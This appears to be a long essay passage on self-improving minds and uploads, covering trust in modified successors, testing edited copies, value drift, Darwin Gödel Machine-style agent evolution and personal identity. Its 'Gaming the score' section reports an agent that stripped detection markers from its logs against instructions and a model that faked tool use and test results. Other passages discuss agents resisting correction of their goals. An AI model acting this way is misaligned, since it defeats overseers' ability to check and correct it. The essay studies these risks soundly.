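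A sentence that refers to itself shows how this works. Let *G* be the sentence "the system gives *G* a probability below one half". If the probability were below one half, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of *G*. If it were above one half, the system would be certain that *G* was false. So the probability must be exactly one half. The system can't be sure of the exact value, only of ranges around it, and this slight uncertainty prevents a contradiction. The scheme shows that a reasoner could know its own beliefs almost completely, but Demski and colleagues note that no computer could feasibly carry it out.

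Scott Garrabrant and colleagues took a step towards a computable version in 2016 with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and adjusts them so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. A reasoner that uses this method gains a form of trust in its later self. In the long run, if it considers only cases in which its later self will give a statement a probability above 70 per cent, it will already give that statement a probability of about 70 per cent or more. It can defer to its later self without knowing what arguments that later self will find, which the program at the dam could not do.

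But "in the long run" is an important limitation, because there is no fixed bound on how long that takes. Demski and colleagues point out that such a reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything. Trusting later beliefs also differs from trusting later decisions, and they report that logical induction does not yet support a suitable version of the decision theory they want to use.

#### Trusting later decisions

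Demski and colleagues define one version of an agent as trusting another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent acts as it would have wanted to commit to acting before it knew what situation it would face.

The result is easy to show if the agent chooses its responses to all situations in a single calculation and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on how it thinks. Modifying itself can then achieve nothing that it could not achieve by choosing the same behaviour from the start. But this case involves only one decision, so no version of the agent has to trust another.

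An agent that decides about one situation at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. An agent that expects its other self to press red will press red too, and would have done better to modify itself beforehand. Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such failures don't occur. They also assume that each modification changes only one response, and that the agent can estimate how good its later choice will be before knowing what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Under these and a few other assumptions, they prove that the agent never strictly prefers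 to modify itself.

They describe their results as sketches and this last assumption as rather strong. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of working notes, relaxes the assumption. An error in the agent's estimate raises the most it could expect to gain from modifying itself by no more than the size of the error. For trust to be complete, the errors would have to shrink towards zero as the agent learned.

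The theorem also covers only an agent leaving itself unchanged, whereas a real self-improving mind would also need to change how it thinks and still trust the result. The theorem's agents already choose the best action according to their beliefs, however much calculation that takes, so they would gain nothing from thinking faster or more cleverly.

### Could an upload use any of this?

An upload comes without axioms or a utility function, but she would have part of what a Gödel machine needs. She runs on ordinary computer hardware, which engineers can describe exactly, and her snapshot is a full record of her starting state. That would be enough to prove some changes harmless. Suppose that engineers write a faster version *g* of the rule *f* that updates one type of brain unit, and prove that *g*(*s*, *x*) = *f*(*s*, *x*) for every state *s* and every set of signals *x*. After one step, every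 unit is in the same state as under the old rule. It therefore sends the same signals, so the next step is also the same, and so on for the rest of the run. The engineers would have proved that the whole emulation works as before, without knowing how any of it produces thought.

This covers only changes that leave her thinking as it was. To prove that a change improved her judgement, engineers would need a formal statement of what she wants, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that a human or an AI may not fully understand its own goals. She could write down a utility function anyway, but the proof would apply only to what she had written. If she forgot to include her friends, the engineers might prove that losing interest in them would be an improvement.

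Löb's theorem would not prevent an upload from trusting a modified copy of herself. Schmidhuber asks whether humans are probabilistic Gödel machines and answers, "We do not know. We think they better be." But people often change their habits without proving anything, and they expect to reason sensibly tomorrow without deriving that from axioms. An upload could trust her successor just as informally, and could be mistaken in the same way. Löb's theorem would become an obstacle again if she relied on an automatic proof checker to approve her edits and used it to approve a checker as strong as itself.

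The limit on tests applies to the upload, and in one respect more than to a biological person. Moser and colleagues exempt any test that consults a human, because a human is not a computable procedure that always stops with an answer. An upload who must accept or reject a candidate by a deadline, without outside help, is such a procedure. A possible successor could therefore contain a copy of her, run it to find out what she will decide, and turn out well only if she rejects it. She is unlikely to meet this successor unless someone builds it to defeat her. The gradual loss in the ten-task example could happen without an opponent. If she approved each edit after examining it for an hour, she could score higher every time while losing abilities that take days to show.

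## Changing a copy, testing it and keeping what works

An upload who cannot prove that a change is safe can first try it on a copy of herself. The procedure is a cycle:

1. She saves a snapshot.
2. Engineers start a duplicate from the snapshot and alter it.
3. The duplicate takes a set of tests.
4. If the duplicate does better than an unaltered copy, the upload adopts the change. If not, the engineers discard it and start again from the snapshot.

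She can adopt the change in two ways. The duplicate can replace her, but it will remember the tests and not what the original did in the meantime. Or the engineers can make the same edit to the original, who keeps her recent memories. But her synapses will have changed since the snapshot, so the edit may not work quite as it did in the duplicate. Pausing the original during the tests avoids this problem.

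If the duplicate can no longer speak, or wakes in a panic that doesn't subside, the original is unharmed. But the snapshot doesn't protect her against a harmful change that passes the tests. Suppose an edit weakens her habit of doubting her own conclusions. The duplicate finishes the test problems sooner, gets just as many right, and takes over. She then judges the next edit with less doubt than the original would have, and every later snapshot contains the damage. The old snapshot still exists, but nobody has a reason to return to it until something goes wrong, and by then she could lose years of memories by going back. She could look for such damage by occasionally waking an old copy and asking what it thinks of her.

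Restoring a snapshot also can't undo what an altered copy has done in the outside world, such as sending messages or spending money, so the engineers would have to run the tests on an isolated computer.

### Why most accepted changes may be useless

Suppose one change in a hundred helps, and 80 per cent of helpful changes and 5 per cent of useless ones pass the tests. Out of 10,000 changes, 100 help, and 80 of these pass. But 495 of the 9,900 useless changes also pass, so only 80 of the 575 changes that pass, about 14 per cent, are improvements.

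In general, if a fraction *p* of changes help, and the tests accept a fraction *a* of the helpful changes and *b* of the useless ones, the share of accepted changes that are real improvements is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

When helpful changes are rare, accepting fewer unhelpful changes matters far more than accepting more helpful ones. Tests that accepted every helpful change would raise the share of accepted changes that are helpful from 14 to only 17 per cent, while cutting the proportion of unhelpful changes accepted to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 89 per cent.

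| Tests | Helpful changes accepted | Useless changes accepted | Real improvements among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false acceptances | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| The same tests passed twice, with independent errors | 64 | about 25 | 72% |
| 0.1% false acceptances | 80 | about 10 | 89% |

Many changes to a working brain would do some harm, so adopting useless ones could do more than waste effort. Suppose each helpful change makes the upload 1 per cent more able, each useless one makes her 0.2 per cent less able, and the effects multiply. With the first set of tests, she would adopt the 575 changes that passed and end up about 18 per cent less able than when she started. With the last set, she would become more than twice as able.

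Repeating the tests helps only if a useless change passed the first time by luck. If the tests don't check for a problem, such as the lasting pain of the NR2B mice, a change that causes it will pass every time.

### How long it takes to test a person

Ruling out luck takes many tasks. Suppose an upload solves half of a set of hard problems, and a change would raise this to 55 per cent. If the tests are to accept such a change 80 per cent of the time, and a change with no effect 5 per cent of the time, each version has to attempt about

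(1.64 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,200 problems

A margin of 1.64 standard errors limits false acceptances to 5 per cent, and 0.84 is the extra margin needed to catch 80 per cent of real improvements. Limiting false acceptances to 0.1 per cent replaces 1.64 with 3.09 and raises the total to about 3,100 problems. If each problem takes a day, testing each version takes more than eight years of subjective time.

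Shorter problems would shorten the test, but they would mostly measure quickness. General ability includes learning an unfamiliar subject, noticing after a month that a project is going wrong, and staying sane, none of which an examiner can observe in an afternoon.

Copying shortens some of these tests. If 3,100 duplicates each take one problem, the whole set takes a day. The examiners can also reuse the problems, because copies that start from the same snapshot have never seen them. But copying cannot shorten a test of long-term effects. Examiners can't find out whether an edit leads to depression in the fifth year unless some copy lives for five years. At a thousand times human speed this takes less than two calendar days, but the copy still experiences all five years. Other uploads running at the same speed would also experience five years in which to notice what was happening and respond.

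### Evolving an upload

An evolutionary algorithm could run this cycle automatically, without anyone understanding the brain. It would make many randomly altered copies of an upload, keep those that did best on tests of intelligence, and alter these again. People who worry about AI risk have discussed this as a way for uploads to become much more intelligent before neuroscientists can explain how brains work.

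The obvious danger is value drift, because tests of intelligence don't check what a copy wants. One suggested precaution is to leave a long time between generations, so that the improved copies can work out how to make the search safer. Another is to stop once the copies are somewhat more intelligent than any human, and have them look for a better method, such as designing a safe AI from scratch. Both precautions slow the search, so a rival who ignored them could get ahead. They would work only if everyone with the technology cooperated, or if a regulator or a single owner controlled it. A single owner would also decide what kind of mind the search produced.

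Most changes to a working brain would make it worse, so the search would also create many damaged people. In the example above, 9,900 of the 10,000 changes don't help. If a tenth of the copies with those changes suffered, and each test lasted a subjective year, the search would cause 990 years of suffering to find 80 improvements.

Nearly all of these copies would bear the risk for someone else's benefit, whereas a patient who agrees to risky surgery hopes to benefit from it herself. This weakens the defence that the upload volunteered and that each copy remembers volunteering. A modified copy might also no longer agree to the tests, or might be too damaged to object. Short early tests would help, because the engineers could pause a badly damaged copy within minutes. They would still have to decide what to do with the copies who were healthy but no better than before. After a year of tests,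 each would have memories that no one else had, and engineers who discarded the change would have to end her life or pay to keep her running. If uploads are conscious, as Chalmers argues, this is a serious objection to running the search at all.

The people willing to do it might also be unusually reckless. Early scanning methods would probably destroy the brain, so they would attract people who tolerate risk. Anyone who then evolved copies of herself would have to be untroubled by creating damaged ones. Selecting embryos for genes linked to intelligence, and uploading the adults they became, would produce fewer damaged minds, because ordinary development would shape each brain. The gains would probably be smaller, and each generation would take decades.

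### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar search on language-model agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replacing the Gödel machine's proofs with programming tests. Each agent consisted of a language model and a Python program that supplied its instructions, tools and working methods. An agent could rewrite the program but not the model. The first agent could do little more than run commands, read files and overwrite them.

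Each round of the search had five steps:

1. The system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second language model read the parent's log from a task it had failed, and proposed one improvement.
3. The parent edited its own program accordingly, which produced a child.
4. The child attempted ten programming tasks, and more if it did well enough.
5. Every child that could still edit code joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

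The chance of picking an agent as a parent was proportional to

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−10(*α* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *α* is the share of tasks the agent solved and *n* is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times as much as one that solves a fifth. After nine working children, its weight has fallen to 0.05, so the search turns to less explored agents.

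On SWE-bench, where agents fix real problems in Python projects, the score rose from 20 to 50 per cent over 80 rounds. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent in a separate run. The Polyglot agent had scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search. Some drop on the full benchmark is expected, because the agent that scores highest on a small set of tasks has usually been lucky or has adapted to those tasks.

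The most useful changes let the agents replace one passage of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. A language model that could read the program proposed every change, but only about half of the children could still edit code, so random changes to a brain might well do worse.

#### How much came from self-improvement

Zhang and colleagues also ran simpler versions of the search. In one, the first agent made every edit, even after better agents had been produced. The gains soon tapered off, and the best SWE-bench score was 39 per cent. Using improved agents as editors, which is self-improvement in the strict sense, therefore accounted for 11 of the 30 points the full system gained. This comparison favours the full system, which cost about $22,000 per run, against $10,000 for the simpler version. The researchers left open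 whether the full system would have kept improving beyond 80 rounds.

The archive mattered more. When each agent could build only on the latest working version, the score reached 23 per cent. Two ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their own parents, so a rule of keeping only improvements would have discarded them. An upload who followed the same strategy would sometimes have to continue from a version of herself that was worse than the one before.

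#### A discredited benchmark

The SWE-bench figures call for some caution. They come from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of tasks that people had checked were solvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, a 2026 audit by OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability.

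The first and best agents used the same model, so any test material in its training data could have helped both, which makes the improvement more credible than either score. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score, although that run had not used Polyglot tasks. Other transfers produced smaller gains. When the researchers ran the best agent from the Polyglot run with two different Claude models, it beat the first agent by only about one point with each.

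#### Gaming the score

The researchers found no sign of cheating in the main runs, but found some in a side experiment. With very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote as if it had used a tool when it hadn't, and even made up test results. They ran the search again to stop this. Their program added markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool, and if those markers appeared in the model's own text, the scoring code counted the tool use as fake.

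One agent achieved a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers from the log, against its instructions, so the scoring code could no longer detect pretence. The best agent that didn't do this scored 1.67 out of 2. The scoring code was hidden from the agents, and Zhang and colleagues report that such gaming was more common when agents could see the code. A snapshot would not have helped, because the agent that passed was working properly.

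### Letting more of the system change

Three later systems kept the basic cycle but changed how the search chose parents, proposed changes or tested them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, chooses parents by how well their descendants perform. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets agents rewrite the procedure for proposing changes. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the tests improve along with the agents.

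| System | What changed | What stayed fixed | Source of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's program | The models, the method of proposing changes, the rule for choosing parents | Existing coding benchmarks |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's program | The tests | Existing coding benchmarks |
| Hyperagents | The agent's program, including the method of proposing changes | The models, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents | Benchmarks, human decisions and a robot simulator |
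| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The agent's program and the AI judges | The models, the scoring procedure and the examples used to check the judges | Benchmarks and AI judges |

#### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent that does well may still produce modified copies that do badly. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore pools an agent's results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its descendants solve 20 of 100, while agent B solves 20 of 60 and its descendants solve 60 of 100. The pooled rates are 31 per cent for A's family and 50 per cent for B's, so the search will usually choose B as the next parent. The choice is partly random, which gives families with few results a chance of being chosen.

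*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, perfect knowledge of these family rates would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. In practice the search has only estimates of these rates, and there is no way to know how descendants that don't yet exist will perform.

#### Improving the method of improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses coding skill for both its tasks and its self-modification, so progress on one can help the other. This wouldn't work for an agent that wrote poetry, because writing better poems wouldn't make it better at editing its program. A hyperagent can directly improve how it edits its program. Some hyperagents began keeping notes between rounds and tracking which changes had worked.

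The hyperagents' score rose from 0 to 71 per cent in 100 rounds on a test of predicting which papers a conference would accept. The starting score exaggerates the gain, because the first agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format. An existing human-designed system scored 63 per cent. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers adapted to the task by hand scored 59 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference from the hyperagents' score.

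There is stronger evidence that the method of improvement itself got better. The original procedure for proposing changes made almost no progress in 50 rounds on a new task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems, while procedures that had evolved on paper review and robot control made substantial progress. Zhang and colleagues stress that this doesn't establish self-accelerating improvement.

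#### Changing the tests

The Red Queen Gödel Machine divides the search into periods. Within each period, one AI judge grades every agent, while the system tests possible replacements for the judge on examples with known answers, such as mathematical proofs that humans have graded. At the end of the period, the best replacement takes over only if it beats the current judge. After a replacement, the system deletes the scores that depended on the old judge, because scores from two judges are not comparable.

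Iacob and colleagues compared this with a fixed-judge search that combined hyperagents with the Huxley method. On DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, the fixed-judge search stopped finding better agents partway through. Its best agent passed 75.0 per cent of tasks that the search had not used, while the Red Queen's passed 82.1 per cent. Both used GPT-6 Astra, a leading model of September 2026, at its low reasoning setting.

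With a basic program, the same model passed 68.8 per cent at low effort and 83.0 per cent at high effort. The evolved program added about 13 points at low effort but less than 3 at high effort, where it passed 85.7 per cent. Much of what the search found seems to substitute for letting the model think longer.

It was harder to tell what had improved when there was no objective test. Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 40.5 per cent of the papers by the Red Queen system's best paper-writing agent, compared with 21.8 per cent for the fixed-judge search. But one reviewer accepted 5 per cent of the Red Queen agent's papers and another accepted 86 per cent. The more lenient reviewer, which came from the fixed-judge search, also accepted AI-written papers up to 1.9 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues reduced this bias by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers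 that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80 per cent of the human decisions.

### What an upload could borrow

None of the four systems changed the language model. They resemble an upload who improves her tools, notes and working habits but leaves her brain alone. Other recent systems change different parts of the surrounding software. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its tools during a task. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Dream-RSI improves its exploration strategy and leaves the coding agent unchanged.

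The systems also depended on outside feedback, such as whether a program ran correctly or how people had graded a proof. Zhang and colleagues, who separately built a self-improving program modelled on a quine, point out that language models without such feedback often make their answers worse by revising them. An upload could find outside tests for her mathematics or programming, but there is no answer key for judgement or kindness. She could ask friends to compare the altered copy with the old one, as human graders check the Red Queen's judges. But if her friends tended to trust confident people, each round would favour a more confident copy, whether or not her judgement had improved.

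## Whether goals and identity survive the changes

Friends who choose between copies of an upload could change its character without meaning to. Many writers on AI expect a designed program to protect its goals from this sort of change. The standard argument for this, from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, relies on assumptions that may not hold for an uploaded person.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

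Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, considers what a capable machine would do if it could rewrite itself. His argument has five premises:

1. The agent has a goal and chooses the actions most likely to achieve it.
2. Some of those actions would change its own software or hardware.
3. The agent can predict, at least roughly, how such a change would affect its later behaviour.
4. A version of the agent with a different goal would usually do less for the present one.
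5. The agent judges all of this by the goal it has now.

The agent will therefore avoid changes that alter its goal. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books and then acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion. By the standard of its original goal, this would be a disaster lasting for the rest of its existence. A better algorithm would also last, so the agent has equally strong motives to improve itself and to do so carefully.

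For Omohundro, the first premise is partly true by definition, since it describes what he means by an intelligent system. He also argues that less consistent systems will remove their own inconsistencies. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel, so she has a reason to remove the inconsistency. But that reason doesn't determine which of the three preferences she should drop, and each choice would give her different goals.

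The fifth premise depends on how the designers specified the goal. A chess robot might count its wins in a register. If its goal is a high number in the register, it can raise the number without playing, but doing so achieves nothing if its goal is to win actual games.

Omohundro allows three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for storing a different one. It might take up so much memory that deleting unused parts would be worthwhile. Or the agent might gain by changing its goals where others can see it, since an agent that really wants revenge is dangerous to attack. Häggström, Yampolskiy and the economist James Miller develop this last case in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). An AI facing blackmail could make itself hate giving in, and blackmailers who knew this would have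 no reason to threaten it. The change works only if it is genuine, so the AI would keep its new goal even after it became too powerful to blackmail.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but deny that giving one up is irrational. They argue that once the agent has dropped the goal, it no longer has any reason to pursue it, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has. This may be right about rationality, but Omohundro's prediction needs only a claim about behaviour. An agent that selects whatever it expects to serve its present goal will not choose to drop that goal, whether or not dropping it would be irrational.

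### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their example, an AI plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose that it now wins 60 per cent of its games, and that after the command it would play carelessly and win 10 per cent. The agents differ in how they value typing the command:

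| Agent | Judges future games by | Expects future moves from | Value of not typing it | Value of typing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present way of playing | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present way of playing | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The way it will actually play then | 0.6 | 0.1 |

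The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it doesn't realise that it would play differently afterwards, so it might type the command by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. To have that reason, an agent must judge the future by its present goals, as the ignorant agent does, and also foresee what its changed self would do.

For the realistic agent, the value of an action is

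*Q* = E[ *u*<sub>now</sub> + *γ* *V*<sub>now</sub>(*π*<sub>next</sub>) ]

Here E is the average over possible outcomes, *u*<sub>now</sub> is the utility of the next step under the agent's present utility function, and *V*<sub>now</sub> is the value of everything after that under the same function. The discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. *π*<sub>next</sub> is the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that the agent will have after this action. The ignorant agent uses its present policy instead of *π*<sub>next</sub>, and the hedonistic agent uses its next utility function instead of its present one.

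Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by its original utility function. Installing a policy that would do worse in even one situation that might arise has a lower value than keeping an optimal one, so the agent chooses a different action. The same reasoning applies to each later version. The agent can still accept harmless changes, such as a faster way to reach the same decisions. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that such an agent keeps its utility function if it modifies itself only for a definite gain. The newer proof covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

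Even if the theorem holds, the agent could tamper with the chess program so that it reports false wins. An agent that succeeds in preserving its goal will also resist its designers' attempts to correct that goal if they gave it the wrong one.

### Agents that make small mistakes

The proof assumes an agent that always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose choices can fall short of the best by a small amount *ε*. They found that the ability to self-modify can turn this small error into a total loss.

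The reason is discounting. Suppose an agent can earn up to 1 unit of utility per step, and each step counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, so that *γ* = 0.99. The most it can earn, in discounted terms, is 1/(1 − *γ*) = 100. If a modification will cost it *δ* from step *t* onwards, the agent counts that today as only *γ*<sup>*t*−1</sup>*δ*. A choice that falls within its margin of error can therefore cost its later self as much as

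*δ* = *ε* / *γ*<sup>*t*−1</sup>

With *ε* = 0.01, the possible loss is about 0.03 at step 100, 1.5 at step 500, and the full 100 shortly after step 900. An agent that discounts by 10 per cent per step could lose everything it had left to gain before step 70.

Mistakes about values or facts don't grow like this. Suppose an agent chooses perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step. However long it has been running, it can lose at most 2 of the 100 units from then on. Each version acts on the same slightly mistaken view, which never gives it a reason to install a successor it considers worse.

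These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They also assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody corrects it. An agent that truly cared less about later years would lose nothing that mattered to it. But an agent may discount the future only because distant consequences are hard to calculate. An upload who, for that reason, judged each edit by its effects over the coming year could approve one that made her miserable in the tenth year. Knowing that she makes mistakes wouldn't necessarily protect her, because her reasoning about them would be just as fallible.

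### Values that an upload cannot look up

Unlike all these agents, an upload has no utility function to consult. An edit meant to sharpen an upload's childhood memories might also weaken her affection for her sister, and she would have no simple way to check. Even if her values survived the edit, she would still have to trust her successor's reasoning.

She may also want some of her values to change. If she is jealous, for example, she might wish she were not. By Omohundro's argument, she should protect her present goals, but she currently has both the jealousy and the wish to be rid of it. She could decide to protect only the values she endorses when she thinks about them calmly. This rule is sensible for a first edit but less secure after several, because endorsing a value is also something her brain does, and an edit could alter that too.

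She could not name some other changes in advance, because people expect experience to teach them what is worth caring about. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers build an agent to learn its values, and its utility function changes as it learns, a realistic agent will want to switch the learning off, because its later self would work for something other than what it wants today. Someone who had protected her values this strictly at 15 would still have them at 50. An upload therefore needs to distinguish drift from growth, but the theorem treats both as losses.

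### How fast values could drift

Suppose that each round of changes preserves 99 per cent of what an upload values. If every round removes 1 per cent of whatever is left, regardless of what earlier rounds removed, the share remaining after *n* rounds is

0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

If each round of self-modification preserves 99 per cent of what remains of a mind's original values, half are gone after 69 rounds and about 37 per cent remain after 100. To keep 90 per cent after 100 rounds, the mind would need to preserve about 99.9 per cent each time. A test that measured its values to within 2 per cent could miss the loss in every round.

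The calculation fails if the losses are not independent. Each edit might damage the same few values. If only a tenth of her values were fragile, she could never lose more than that tenth. Losses could also speed up if an early edit weakened her habit of doubting her own conclusions.

Drift grows more slowly when its direction is random than when it is consistent. If a trait such as patience moves up or down one point at random in each round, it will typically be about 10 points from where it began after 100 rounds. If every edit moves it one point the same way, it will be 100 points away. The friends who always favour the confident copy cause this faster kind of drift.

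Repair makes the biggest difference. Suppose that after every round she compares herself with an early snapshot and recovers half of whatever is missing. The loss never reaches 2 per cent, however many rounds there are. But she would need a way to measure what was missing, and she would also undo half of any change of mind she had good reasons for.

A single percentage doesn't show which values a mind has lost. Losing interest in jazz and losing interest in other people's suffering might both count as a 1 per cent loss.

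### Selection among copies

The values of a population of uploads can change even if nobody edits anyone and every copy is perfect. Hanson expected this to happen quickly. Suppose a contract lawyer has no strong feelings about having copies. Someone offers to lend her the price of a new computer brain for a copy, who will repay the loan from its wages. If she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, she may well agree. Other lawyers find working for such low wages unbearable and refuse. Before long, most contract lawyers are copies of the few who agreed.

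Suppose that 1 upload in 1,000 is like this lawyer, and that uploads like her triple in number each round while the rest double. The ratio of these uploads to the rest grows by half each round, so they make up about half of the population after 17 rounds and more than 99 per cent after 30, without anyone's mind having changed.

Hanson thought that lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with unusual values, since such people would be the most likely to repay. He also expected selection to change attitudes to death. Uploads would make some copies for risky ventures, and these copies would probably run out of money and lose their hardware. One upload might think of this as dying, and another as no worse than forgetting what happened at a party where she got drunk. Uploads with the second view would take more of these risks and become more common in the long run.

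According to Hanson, enthusiasm for copying would not be enough to succeed, because people who made copies recklessly would go broke. Selection would favour whatever values brought a family of copies the highest financial return over many generations. He also mentions, but doesn't recommend, using drugs or torture to change an upload's values, and rerunning the attempt from the same starting point until it worked.

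Preserving her own values does not protect an upload against selection. She might stay exactly as she was and still be outnumbered by people who regard her as old-fashioned. Only limits on copying, or on who can pay for it, would prevent that. Hanson's forecast also assumes that uploads can sell their work. If other AI could do the same jobs more cheaply, borrowing to make copies would be unprofitable, and this selection would weaken.

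### Would she still be the same person?

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. On the psychological view, a later person is the same as an earlier one if memories, character and intentions connect them in the right way. On the bodily view, the later person must have the same living body or brain. Derek Parfit argued that people care too much about which answer is true, and that what matters is how strongly a future person is connected to one's present mind, which is a matter of degree.

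The strict bodily view implies that no upload is the person whose brain was scanned. A looser version could count the upload's hardware as her body. The three accounts then give different results for the changes an upload might make:

| Account | Gradual change | Sudden redesign | Restoration after a failed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | She survives if each stage overlaps enough with the last | She survives only if enough of her memory and character does | The restored copy is the person who saved the snapshot |
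| Bodily, counting hardware as the body | She survives while the same hardware runs her | She survives, whatever happens to her mind | She survives only on the same hardware |
| Parfit's | What matters fades as the connections weaken | Little of what matters may be left | Almost everything that matters is left, apart from recent experience |

#### Gradual change

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid imagined an old general who remembers being a young officer but has forgotten his boyhood, which the officer remembered. If memory alone makes someone the same person, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. Defenders of the psychological view usually reply that a chain of overlapping memories is enough. That makes the general and the boy the same person, but it also means an upload could change in almost any way and remain the same person,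 if the changes were gradual. She could replace 1 per cent of her mind at a time until none of her original memories or values were left, and each version would still overlap almost completely with the last.

Parfit used series like this one to argue that the question "Is it still her?" has no interesting answer for some versions in the middle. His view fits this case better than the chain does. The upload can see that the last version shares nothing with her and decide that she has little reason to want it for her own sake, without finding the exact step at which she would cease to exist.

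The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed a middle course for people who want neither to stay the same nor to grow without limit, in which they change only as fast as they can roughly comprehend the changes. In practice, an upload would stop when she could no longer follow what was happening to her. This rules out a sudden redesign but permits a long series of small ones. It limits how fast she changes, but not how far, so she could understand every step and still become someone she would have hated to become. She might also feel that she understood a change when she didn't, just as a language model can give reasons for a word it didn't choose.

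#### Sudden redesign

If engineers replaced most of a software mind's memories and character overnight, the psychological view of identity would count the original mind as dead and a new one as running on the same computer. A thought experiment that Parfit discusses counts against this view. A surgeon tells a prisoner that he will tamper with the prisoner's brain until his memories and character are gone, and that the prisoner will be in pain throughout. The prisoner dreads the pain, including the part that will come after his memories have gone. If he is right to dread that later pain, something other than his psychology makes him the same person throughout the operation.

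An upload might feel the same dread about a redesign. She would have less reason than the prisoner to trust that dread, since he can at least think that the pain will happen in his own brain. Her program could move to another machine from one second to the next without her noticing, and it is hard to believe that the move would make the pain someone else's.

#### Restoration after a failed change

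Suppose a software mind edits herself, the edit goes wrong, and her friends restore her from yesterday's snapshot. Some people object that restoring her breaks her stream of consciousness, so the restored copy is only a replacement. Wiley (2019), who writes for the Carboncopies Foundation, rejects the objection as unsubstantiated. He adds that some medical cases ought to count as such a break already, and that people don't treat those patients as new people. How people treat the patients shows what they believe more than what is true, and someone who thinks identity depends on bodily continuity could reply that each patient kept the same brain.

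A harder problem arises if the altered version is still running when the restored copy starts, because both remember saving the snapshot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes first-person memory as one source of evidence about who is who, but here it supports both equally. They can't both be identical to the original, because they are not identical to each other. On Parfit's view, this is not a tragedy, since each has nearly everything that matters in survival.

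Switching off the altered version would then erase a day of experience, or ten years if her friends had waited that long. They couldn't simply move the memories of those years into the restored copy. *Mind uploading and continuity* (2025) points out that a memory consists of changes to connections throughout a network, relative to its earlier state, so the same changes may not mean the same thing in a copy that has diverged. The essay suggests recording everything that reaches one copy's senses and playing it to the other. The restored copy would then have something like the same experiences, but ten years of recordings would take her ten years of subjective time to live through.

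### Agar's objection

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011) that uploading is irrational from the point of view of self-interest, because there will always be some risk that it fails. He thinks John Searle's argument that computers cannot think might be correct. If it is, the person who uploads dies, and a machine that only resembles her carries on.

Levy (2011), in *Searle's wager*, replies that a rule against doing anything that might cause death is useless, because too many ordinary actions carry that risk. He also thinks the risk is lower than Agar supposes. Agar answered him in the same journal, according to *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014).

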